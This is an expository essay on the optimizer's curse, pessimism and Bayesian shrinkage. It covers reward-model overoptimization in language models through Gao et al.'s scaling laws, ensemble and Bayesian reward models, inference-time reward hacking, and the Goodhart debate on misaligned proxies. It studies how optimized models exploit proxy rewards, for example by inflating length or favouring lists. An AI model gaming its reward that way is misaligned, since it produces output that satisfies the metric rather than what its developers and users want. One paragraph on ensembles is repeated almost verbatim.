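Suppose one route is worth 50 points and the robot's estimate of it is off by at most 3. A hundred other routes are worth nothing, but the robot's estimates of them could be off by up to 60. If the robot overestimates one of these by 54 points, it takes that route and loses 50. The bound allows for a loss of up to 3 + 60 = 63.

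A pessimistic robot subtracts each route's maximum error, u, from its estimate. No score can then exceed the route's true value, so the last term disappears and the bound becomes

$$\mu_j-\mu_i\;\le\;\min_x\Big[(\mu_j-\mu_x)+2u_x\Big]$$

Here this is at most 6 points, however many bad routes there are. The one well-measured good route has saved the choice.

Pessimism helps less if the good route is the poorly measured one. If a route worth 50 has a possible error of 60, and a route worth 20 has a possible error of 3, the pessimistic robot may take the second and earn 30 points less. Buckman and colleagues also analyze robots that subtract only a fraction of u, and find that the best fraction is generally between zero and one. But Alice could find that fraction only by trying out the resulting policies, which she can't do in this problem.

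The bound covers the worst case and uses no prior. But Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems resemble the worst case because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data are uninformative about most of them. The first claim amounts to a low prior mean. An agent that believed it would already shrink its high estimates of poorly measured policies, without a separate rule for pessimism.

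In gridworld tests, the literal agent did well when a random policy had collected the data and badly when a nearly deterministic one had, because the log then contained little data on most actions. An agent that subtracted a penalty based on its uncertainty did better than all the others. For neural networks, where good uncertainty estimates weren't available, the penalty instead applied to departures from the policy that had collected the data. On four simple video games, this mostly combined the strengths of imitation and literal planning, but in one of them, Freeway, it barely improved on imitation even where the literal agent was close to optimal.

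Buckman and colleagues show that penalizing an agent for departing from the policy that collected its data is a special case of penalizing it for uncertainty. In this case the agent treats everything unfamiliar as maximally uncertain, so the penalty remains however much data it has. The KL penalty for language models similarly doesn't adjust to how uncertain the learned reward is.

### When does pessimism beat neutrality?

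Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare pessimism with its alternatives in the simplest version of the problem. There are several actions, and the agent has n_i noisy measurements of action i. It scores each action by

$$V_i+\frac{a}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where V_i is the average measurement. The agent is pessimistic if a is negative, neutral if a is zero, and optimistic if a is positive.

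The three rules are about equally good by the most common standard, worst-case regret over all possible true values. Each comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, as long as *a* isn't too far from zero. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest measurements, which could be much better or much worse than it looks, and no fixed adjustment protects the agent against both possibilities.

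The rules perform very differently in particular cases. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has plenty of data, while optimism does well if all the bad actions do, since the agent can then rule them out and choose from the rest. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret in every case. They use two mirror-image problems with two actions each, where any rule that does very well on one must do much worse on the other.

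The condition for optimism is harder to meet when there are many actions. Suppose there are ten, and a random five of them have plenty of data. Those five are the five worst actions in only 1 of 252 possible selections. In the other 251, pessimism has a better regret guarantee than optimism. With two actions, one of which has plenty of data, each rule has the better guarantee half the time. Simulations showed the same pattern for actual regret.

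This argument for pessimism is about expected results, averaged over the cases the agent might face, and doesn't assume that the agent dislikes uncertainty. In practice, even more pessimism may be justified, because Alice's drivers probably avoided some routes for good reasons. A route that rarely appears in the log should therefore have a lower prior mean.

The pessimistic rule does perform better than the neutral and optimistic rules under one criterion that Xiao and colleagues introduce. For each problem, they consider how accurately one could estimate the best action's value if told which action it is. They divide the agent's regret by this estimation error and take the worst ratio over all problems. For the pessimistic rule, the ratio stays below a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of measurements. However large the constant, the ratio for the neutral and optimistic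 rules exceeds this limit on some datasets.

Under this criterion, a large regret is acceptable when the best action is hard to measure, which is exactly when pessimism fails. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe their result as a characterization of pessimism, which works well when the data are informative about the value of the best action. They also mention that pessimism follows from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and avoids the optimizer's curse. An agent could want to avoid the curse without accepting the axioms.

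The three rules differ from shrinkage because the shrinkage discount also depends on the estimate and falls at a different rate as the data grow. For the gravel route, V = 60, m = 30 and τ = 20, and suppose a single trip measures its value with a typical error of 40. In this table, the pessimistic rule has a = −24 so that the two discounts start out equal.

| Trips | Shrinkage discount | Pessimistic penalty |
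|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When data are plentiful, quadrupling the number of trips cuts the shrinkage discount to about a quarter but only halves the penalty. The penalty is therefore a rough substitute for shrinkage, and it becomes too cautious as evidence accumulates.

### How far can a reward model be pushed?

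The usual way to measure the damage from a bad proxy in language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

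They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward followed these curves:

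$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and the starting model's gold reward is set to zero. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at 100 answers, for example, the whole gain would be lost at about 5 million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

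Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model five times larger gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

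Ordinary shrinkage can't explain these curves. Gao and colleagues derive the formula m + k(V − m) for a proxy with independent normal errors and point out that, under it, the gold reward always rises with the proxy. They conclude that either the errors aren't independent and normal or something else is happening. They mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

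They attribute part of the gap in the early slope, α, to noise and most of the later decline, β, to these unfamiliar answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy on fresh data at regular intervals reduces the decline but not the noise.

A Bayesian agent could still correct for the decline if it knew that proxies overrate answers far from the base model. It would subtract the expected bias before shrinking the rest, as in the accounting rule for the delivery robot. To do this, it would need an estimate of the bias, which the error variance doesn't provide.

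*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

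### Averaging several reward models

One reward model gives a score but no indication of how reliable it is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance among the five

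"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" used Gao and colleagues' setup with small open models to test three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. In half of the experiments, a quarter of the gold model's labels were flipped, because human raters disagree about that often. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the other two rules.

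In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be twenty times larger to have the same effect, and it greatly reduced performance. With noisy labels, the five reward models' disagreement about the answers grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the language model was trained on their mean, but grew by only 20 percent with the variance penalty. The language model trained on the mean was apparently moving toward answers that some of the reward models overrated.

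Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less encouraging result with human preference data. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separately pretrained models. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

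A chosen summary won if a larger reward model preferred it to one from the original language model. With the largest ensemble members, summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons. Those chosen by the mean of five models that shared their pretraining won 87.3 percent, and those chosen by the mean of five with different pretraining won 90 percent. Replacing the mean with a more cautious rule made little difference. The mean was usually best or nearly best, though the cautious rules did slightly better for smaller models on one task. The minimum did worst overall.

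The minimum also has the reference-point problem of Lavaland's worst-case planner. Human comparisons show only which of two answers to a prompt is better, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change how well the model fits them. If one of the five models happens to score every answer 10 points lower than the others do, it alone sets the minimum for every answer. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by training the models to keep their scores near zero.

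No way of combining the scores helped with errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8 percent of the answers in a chat assistant's training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and became short and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. In each case, all the members gave higher scores to the changed outputs, so a penalty for disagreement did not discourage the change.

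A simple example shows how much averaging reward models can help. Suppose the true values of 1,000 answers have a variance of 1. Each reward model's error is the sum of a part shared by all the models, with variance 0.5, and a part specific to that model, with variance 1. The true values and both parts of the error are normally distributed, and the developer picks the answer with the highest average score across the models.

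| Reward models averaged | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 2.49 |
| Very many | 3.97 | 2.65 |

Averaging five reward models raises the winner's true value by about a fifth, without a penalty or a prior, because it reduces the noise. But the winner still scores far above its true value, and even an infinite ensemble wouldn't fix that, because averaging can't remove the error the models share.

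Disagreement among the models shows only the part of the error they don't share. A developer who treated it as the whole error would conclude that the five-model mean has an error variance of 0.2 and use k = 0.83. They would then forecast 3.52 for the winner, while the correct k of 0.59 gives 2.49.

### Bayesian reward models and caution at inference time

Much recent work applies the penalty when the language model answers, without retraining it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward. Training the network requires sample answers from the language model but no human ratings.

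They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter language model, sampling up to 512 answers per question. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems; MATH-500, a set of harder math problems; and BIG-Bench Hard, a mix of reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on answers to questions from GSM8K's training set. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, at the best number of samples and at 512.

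| Rule for choosing | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Surprisingly, the rule in the last row, which ignores the reward and picks the most typical answer, nearly matches the combined rule on GSM8K and beats it on the other two tests. Much of the improvement therefore can't come from discounting inflated rewards. Typical answers are more often correct, and a Bayesian would include that in the prior mean. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answers that the reward model scored highest out of 512 were almost always wrong, so an agent with an accurate posterior would have mostly disregarded its scores.

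Yu and colleagues contrast their method with that of Huang and colleagues (2025), which keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the base model's. They consider Huang's method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts how strongly the system optimizes the proxy. It derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy must eventually make results worse, and presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting, such as the number of answers to sample.

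Bayesian reward models seem closer to what shrinkage requires. They have a posterior distribution over weights instead of one set of weights, so each answer gets a mean score and a variance. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), earlier models of this kind reduced overoptimization in best-of-n. But the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes the main advantage of Bayesian reward models as supplying a penalty for reinforcement learning, so they too subtract from the mean score.

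One common technique, the Laplace approximation, centers a normal distribution on the weights from ordinary training. The mean score then stays close to the ordinary model's score, so nearly all the added caution comes from the penalty. A prior over a network's weights also differs from a prior over how good answers are.

### Is the penalty shrinkage or aversion?

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

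$$-\beta\log E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Here r is the uncertain reward, and β sets the amount of caution (it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). This expression is the smooth model's score with θ = 1/β, so it approaches the mean reward as β grows and the minimum reward as β shrinks. When r is normally distributed, it is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

This account, in which the mean is neutral and the other two rules are averse to ambiguity, holds only if the distribution of r is an accurate posterior. Five scores from an ensemble aren't one, because they scatter around the ensemble's average and nothing has moved that average toward a prior. With five models, the estimated variance alone is typically off by about 71 percent. The paper says that its formula needs calibrated uncertainty, and suggests that developers who tune λ freely may be compensating for miscalibration.

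Suppose five reward models score answer A at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and answer B at 0, 1, 2.5, 4 and 5. The last two rows of this table are posterior means with m = 0, calculated by assuming that the models' errors are independent and estimating the error variance of each answer's mean score from the spread of its five scores.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |
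| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.00 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 0.80 | A |
| Posterior mean, τ² = 1 | 1.99 | 1.35 | A |
| Posterior mean, τ² = 9 | 2.00 | 2.28 | B |

If answers differ little in quality, so that τ² is 1, shrinkage explains why the variance penalty switches the choice to A. Of the 1.70 points the penalty takes off B, 1.15 are corrected belief and 0.55 are aversion. If τ² is 9, only 0.22 of those points are corrected belief, and the switch to A is due to aversion. The five scores are the same in both cases, so telling which explanation is right requires knowing how much answers vary in quality.

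Published best-of-n experiments report the average gold reward of the chosen answers. No rule that uses only the ensemble's scores can beat ranking the answers by their expected gold reward given those scores on this measure. So when a penalty raises the average above what the ensemble mean achieves, it must do so by ranking answers more accurately. Aversion to uncertainty for its own sake can only lower the average or leave it unchanged.

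The improvement from using the mean of several reward models instead of one, such as the rise from 85.3 to 90 percent in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, shows the benefit of reducing noise. Any further gain from adding a penalty shows the benefit of a better forecast, but not that the penalty was the right size. If a rule gained 10 points by correcting a bias and lost 4 through excessive caution, the measured gain would be 6. The inference is even weaker in reinforcement learning, because a penalty also affects how far the language model moves in a given number of training steps.

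The missing control is a calibrated posterior mean. None of the comparisons by Coste, Eisenstein or Yu and their colleagues includes one. With a gold model it wouldn't be hard to build:

1. Collect answers that cover a wide range of ensemble means and levels of disagreement, including the extreme scores that best-of-n selects.
2. Score them with the gold model, and fit the average gold reward as a function of the mean, the disagreement and how typical the answer is.
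3. Check the result on new prompts. Answers with a forecast of 2 should have an average gold reward of about 2, even if they are the best of thousands.
4. Compare three rules on the same answers: the ensemble mean, the posterior mean and the penalized score.

If the last two choose the same answers, the penalty worked adequately as bias correction. If the posterior mean earns more gold reward while choosing more answers on which the models' scores differ, part of the penalty was aversion to uncertainty, and the difference is the gold reward lost to that aversion. The developer could then check whether the aversion had any benefit, such as fewer very bad answers.

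This control would also catch some errors that all the members share, such as overrating lists. The gold model would score the lists lower, and a forecast that accounted for format would learn to do the same.

The number of answers also matters, because shrinkage and a penalty differ most when every answer scores below the average for its prompt. This happens about a quarter of the time with two answers but practically never with 12,500, so a test with few answers would be more likely to show the difference.

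## What if the agent's prior is wrong?

The proof that shrinkage removes the disappointment on average relies on the true values following the agent's own prior. If they follow a different distribution, an agent can shrink its estimates by the right formula and still be disappointed on average.

In the earlier example of three actions with m = 0 and τ² = σ² = 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20, and the action with that estimate is worth 0.60 on average. An agent that believes τ² is 4 uses k = 0.8 instead of 0.5, so on average it forecasts 0.96 but gets 0.60.

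| Believed τ² | k | Average forecast | Average true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Shrinking with the wrong prior removes two fifths of the curse here and leaves an average disappointment of 0.36. An agent that believes τ² is 0.25 shrinks its estimates too much, so its choice turns out better than it expected by the same amount on average.

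Write m′ and k′ for the prior mean and shrinkage factor that the agent uses, and m and k for the correct ones. For an action with estimate V, the forecast exceeds the expected true value by

$$(k'-k)(V-m)+(1-k')(m'-m)$$

If the agent picks an action at random, a wrong k causes no disappointment on average, because V averages m. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, a wrong k can cause disappointment, which grows with the number of actions. The agent that believes τ² is 4 gets on average 0.65 less than it expects with ten actions and 1.38 less with a thousand. A prior mean that is too high causes the same disappointment however the agent picks its action.

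The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that our priors are generally flatter and wider than the truth, because we use width to express ignorance. A wide prior makes the agent trust its estimates more, so some of the bias survives the correction.

A wrong prior can also change the choice. In the gravel yard, the dirt route beat the gravel route by 38 to 36 when the robot assumed that routes average 30 with a standard deviation of 20. If it had assumed a standard deviation of 30, the gravel route would have won by 40.8 to 39. The gravel route wins once the standard deviation exceeds about 25.5 or, if the standard deviation stays at 20, once the prior mean exceeds about 33.3. Alice would need quite a good record of deliveries to be sure whether the true values are above or below those thresholds.

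### A mixture of imperfect rewards

Armstrong (2019) argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that the Goodhart problem disappears if we properly account for all our uncertainty about the reward. Abram Demski (2019) disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He also retracted his earlier claim that Bayes' rule at least defeats regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law that matches the optimizer's curse.

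Demski starts with an intuition about mixtures of reward functions. An agent with a fixed posterior in effect maximizes the average reward function, and if every function in the posterior is somewhat wrong, the average will be too. The average may be closer to the truth than the individual functions, and so withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees this as only a difference of degree.

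Demski accepts that nobody can do better than maximize expected value given what they know, if the true reward function really is drawn from the agent's distribution or the distribution exactly captures the designer's beliefs. He thinks neither condition is realistic. An agent is a small part of the world it has to model, and a prior written into a program can at best be good enough.

One standard for a good enough prior is calibration, which for Demski means that nobody could improve the agent's estimates by systematically moving them up or down. The agent that believes τ² is 4 fails this test, because anyone who kept a record of its results could correct its forecasts by multiplying them all by the same number. If the agent is *certain* that τ² is 4, even a thousand disappointing choices won't change its forecasts, because its prior gives every other value zero probability.

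An agent that learned from such a record would correct for much of the optimizer's curse. But calibration comes from experience, and an agent that optimizes hard seeks out extreme values, which by definition it has rarely encountered.

A Bayesian agent becomes calibrated in the long run if the truth is among its hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. Without it, more evidence may not help. Suppose Alice approves of crossing the gravel on half of all days, at random, and the robot considers only two hypotheses, that she approves 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. Each approval multiplies the odds in favor of 60 percent by 1.5, and each refusal divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 days, the number of approvals and the number of refusals typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to one. The robot is then nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and a few more years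 of answers may make it nearly certain of the other.

### How much weight does the true reward need?

Demski argues that a broad prior may not help a designer who worries about overconfidence, even though it gives some weight to the true reward function, whatever that is.

Put every reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the agent's probability for the true one. Suppose some plan scores 1 under the true function. Its expected score is at least p, so the plan that the agent chooses must have an expected score of at least p as well. If the chosen plan is worth u under the true function, its expected score can't exceed pu + (1 − p). Therefore

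$$pu+(1-p)\ge p\quad\Rightarrow\quad u\ge 2-\frac1p$$

If p = 0.9, the true function reaches at least 0.89 of its maximum, and if p = 0.6, it reaches at least a third. There is no guarantee if p is 0.5 or lower.

For example, suppose the true reward function and nine false ones each have a probability of 10 percent. One plan scores 1 under the true function and 0.4 under the others, for an average of 0.46. Another scores 0 under the true function and 0.6 under the others, for an average of 0.54, so the agent chooses it. If the probabilities are right, this was a good bet that turned out badly, but the choice is harder to justify if the designer spread the probability broadly just to be safe.

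Demski concedes that the worst case is probably too pessimistic. The functions that keep a high probability all fit the same evidence about what people want, so a plan that scores terribly on one will often score badly on others.

Armstrong made three replies in the discussion:

- He agreed that realizability is necessary, but in his own research he defines the right preferences as the output of a procedure that builds them from observations. They are then among the possibilities by definition, provided the set of possibilities is large enough.
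- The agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem. It is enough if its preferences would recognize a problem as one when it turns up.
- The threshold of one half holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when some key variable runs low, the agent will protect that variable.

The third reply relies on diminishing returns, which also led Armstrong's robot to divide its turns between two squares. Suppose the agent assigns the true reward function a probability of 10 percent. If rewards are proportional to resources, the agent allocates nothing to the good that the true function values. If each reward is instead the logarithm of the share of resources its good receives, the agent allocates 10 percent to that good.

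Without diminishing returns, uncertainty gives an agent little reason to hedge. In an example from the same discussion, an agent thinks it equally likely that its reward is for paper clips or for staples. It will make an object that counts as both only if that object takes less than twice as much metal as a paper clip or a staple.

Demski agreed that a further assumption like Armstrong's is needed, but he preferred one about how the agent learns its hypotheses to one about resources. He also doubted that people have a true utility function that the set could contain. Both agreed that adding this kind of information reduces the problem, but neither claimed to have shown that it removes the problem completely.

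### Maximizing an approximate posterior

*AISC team report* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, combines the two positions. If an agent had an ideal posterior, containing everything its designers know about the reward and the proxy's errors, it should simply maximize expected value. But nobody can supply one, because priors are hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation. The best actions also tend to lie far from the ones on which designers have data, so for those actions the agent has to rely on its prior.

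One of the team's examples shows how detailed a prior may need to be. Suppose true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the proxy's errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. An action that scores 0.4 is probably worth about 0.4, but one that scores 0.6 is probably worth about −0.4, because its error is probably about 1. The expected true value rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy score increases. An agent that didn't know about the cluster at 1 would choose the action that scores 0.6 over the one that scores 0.4.

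An agent with an approximate posterior maximizes an estimate of the ideal posterior mean. Errors in that estimate influence which action it chooses, so the optimizer's curse applies again.

In the example with three actions, suppose the agent has the right prior but computes each posterior mean with an independent error of 0.5.

| Agent | Forecast | True value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
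| Exact posterior means | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Approximate posterior means | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The approximate agent's forecast is much better than the literal agent's, but its choices are slightly worse because the errors now change how it ranks the actions. With a thousand actions, its shortfall would be 0.94.

The agent could shrink its estimates once more. If it knew that its errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would multiply each approximate posterior mean by two thirds and the shortfall would vanish. But if the 0.5 is wrong, the curse returns at a third level. The team doubts that extra levels help, because an agent that knew enough to correct its posterior should have used that knowledge to compute the posterior.

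That seems right for an agent that only thinks harder about the same evidence, but it doesn't apply to one that gets new evidence. Alice's record of past deliveries can reveal errors in the robot's posterior that the robot couldn't find by itself, so scaling its forecasts to fit the record isn't just more guesswork.

The team was interested in soft optimization, which means deliberately not taking the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer, for example, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust and picks at random from the best-scoring 1 percent of it. No action becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most a hundred times as large. This bound doesn't depend on a prior over rewards, but it is only useful if the trusted actions rarely do harm. The agent also gives up whatever it could have gained by searching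 harder. Demski likes that a designer who is more certain about the reward can use a smaller fraction.

### Is a precise prior a wrong-way reduction?

Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) spent about two and a half years at the charity evaluator GiveWell, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argued that the curse should worry anyone who ranks projects under poorly understood uncertainty, and that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic.

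Christian Smith took his title from *Wrong-way reductions*, an essay on the philosophy website Meaningness. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder or even impossible to solve. Smith thinks "find the right prior and apply Bayes' rule" is often such a reduction. An analyst who can't say how much good a project will do may be even less able to say how much good such projects do in general and how far off her estimates tend to be.

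One commenter objected, much as Shah did, that the curse matters only when some projects are better understood than others. Christian Smith replied that even among poorly understood projects, some estimates are more reliable than others, and we don't know how reliable each one is.

He agreed that analysts can use priors, but said that in many situations any particular prior is very hard to defend. The same commenter replied that any particular prior is also very hard to attack. Another participant asked what to do when several priors seem equally reasonable and favor different actions. One could average them, but there are several reasonable ways to do that too.

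The commenter also asked what advice Christian Smith could give about the best-looking action that wouldn't apply equally to an action picked at random. An unreliable prior is a problem for both, so the commenter questioned why the optimizer's curse was to blame. But a wrong k biases the forecast only for actions selected for their estimates, whereas a wrong prior mean also biases it for actions picked at random. People who optimize therefore have a special reason to care about τ² and σ².

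Christian Smith also appealed to venture capitalists, who invest under great uncertainty with a lot of money at stake and rarely do Bayesian calculations. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone does explicit Bayesian calculations, even for choices with no curse to correct. The commenter, who once interned at a small venture capital firm, said that investors there did use numerical estimates, though cruder ones, and that he never heard anyone mention the curse.

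The charge is fair when the choice depends on a number that nobody can estimate well. But a choice rarely depends on the whole prior. In the earlier example, option A has an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, while option B has an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4. With a prior mean of 0, A is better whenever the prior variance τ² is below 7.25, so an analyst who can't decide whether τ² is 0.5 or 5 can still choose A. In the gravel yard example, the better option changes within a much narrower range, so Christian Smith's worry is justified there.

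### Harm without noise

A prior can also go wrong by leaving something out. In that case, the agent can measure everything perfectly and still do harm.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one in the proxy.

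The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If it started from 3 of each, true utility drops from 6 to 4.25. The model contains no uncertainty, so the robot reads x without error. With σ² = 0, k is 1, and shrinkage leaves the proxy unchanged.

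Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that no attribute can keep rising or keep falling forever while the world remains both feasible and at least as good as some fixed level. If this holds, and an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

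Neth thinks this is the wrong condition. Whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends largely on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In his example, a robot that starts with 2 of each attribute raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The condition also rules out every utility function with a lower limit, though a proxy can plainly do harm under such a function.

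Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. When the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. It holds if each attribute starts at 3 but fails if each starts at 2. Neth acknowledges that the condition doesn't establish how soon the harm comes.

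Would a posterior over reward functions help? Suppose a robot assigns 10 percent probability to beauty counting as much as happiness and 90 percent to beauty counting for nothing. Its average reward is x + 0.1y, where x is happiness and y is beauty.

| Probability that beauty counts | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
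| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

A little doubt has a large effect here, because each extra unit of happiness requires a larger sacrifice than the last. Armstrong's third reply relies on this kind of structure. But the result in the 0 percent row doesn't improve if the robot has a thousand reward functions that all omit beauty, because their average omits beauty too, and the theorem applies to the average. Neth makes the same point about using a set of proxies and trying to do well on all of them.

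Changing the proxy over time can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot reaches the best state if someone keeps giving it a new proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Neth objects that someone who could measure which attributes these are wouldn't need a proxy. He would settle for stopping the robot when things start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even the direction is hard to know if the harm comes late or has other possible causes.

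### Does an unknown prior bring ambiguity aversion back?

An agent that doesn't know what its prior should be is in much the same position as Ellsberg's subjects with the unknown urn. Shrinkage was supposed to explain caution without assuming that the agent dislikes unknown odds, but shrinkage requires a prior. The agent can proceed in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about the gravel yard.

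Suppose Alice has records from two other campuses. Routes averaged 30 points on one and 42 on the other, with a standard deviation of 20 on both, and she doesn't know which her campus resembles. Using a prior mean of 42 instead of 30 raises the posterior mean from 38 to 40.4 for dirt and from 36 to 45.6 for gravel.

The robot can put a **prior over priors**. It starts by giving the two campuses equal probability. After updating on its three estimates (40, 20 and 60), it gives 54 percent to the campus with the lower average and 46 percent to the other. The dirt route then has a posterior mean of 39.1 and the gravel route 40.5, so the robot crosses the gravel. It shows no ambiguity aversion, because an average of priors is just another prior.

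This assumes that the robot can list the candidate priors and give them sensible weights. Evidence can correct the weights. With estimates for twenty more routes, the robot could usually tell whether the average was 30 or 42. But it can't discover from the proxy's estimates that the proxy omits something, since all the estimates omit it. And if neither campus resembles Alice's, the robot has the realizability problem again, this time because none of its candidate priors fits.

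**The worst case over a set of priors.** In robust Bayesian analysis, the agent updates every prior in a set and examines the range of results. The choice of prior matters only if different priors favor different actions, in which case the agent needs a further rule. The usual cautious rule is to rank actions by their lowest posterior mean. This is 38 for the dirt route and 36 for the gravel route, so the robot takes the dirt route.

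This is ambiguity aversion applied to priors. A robot that averages over the priors would calculate that this choice gives up 1.4 points. The choice is still much less cautious than that of the planner that assumed the worst *reward function* and scored the gravel route at −20.

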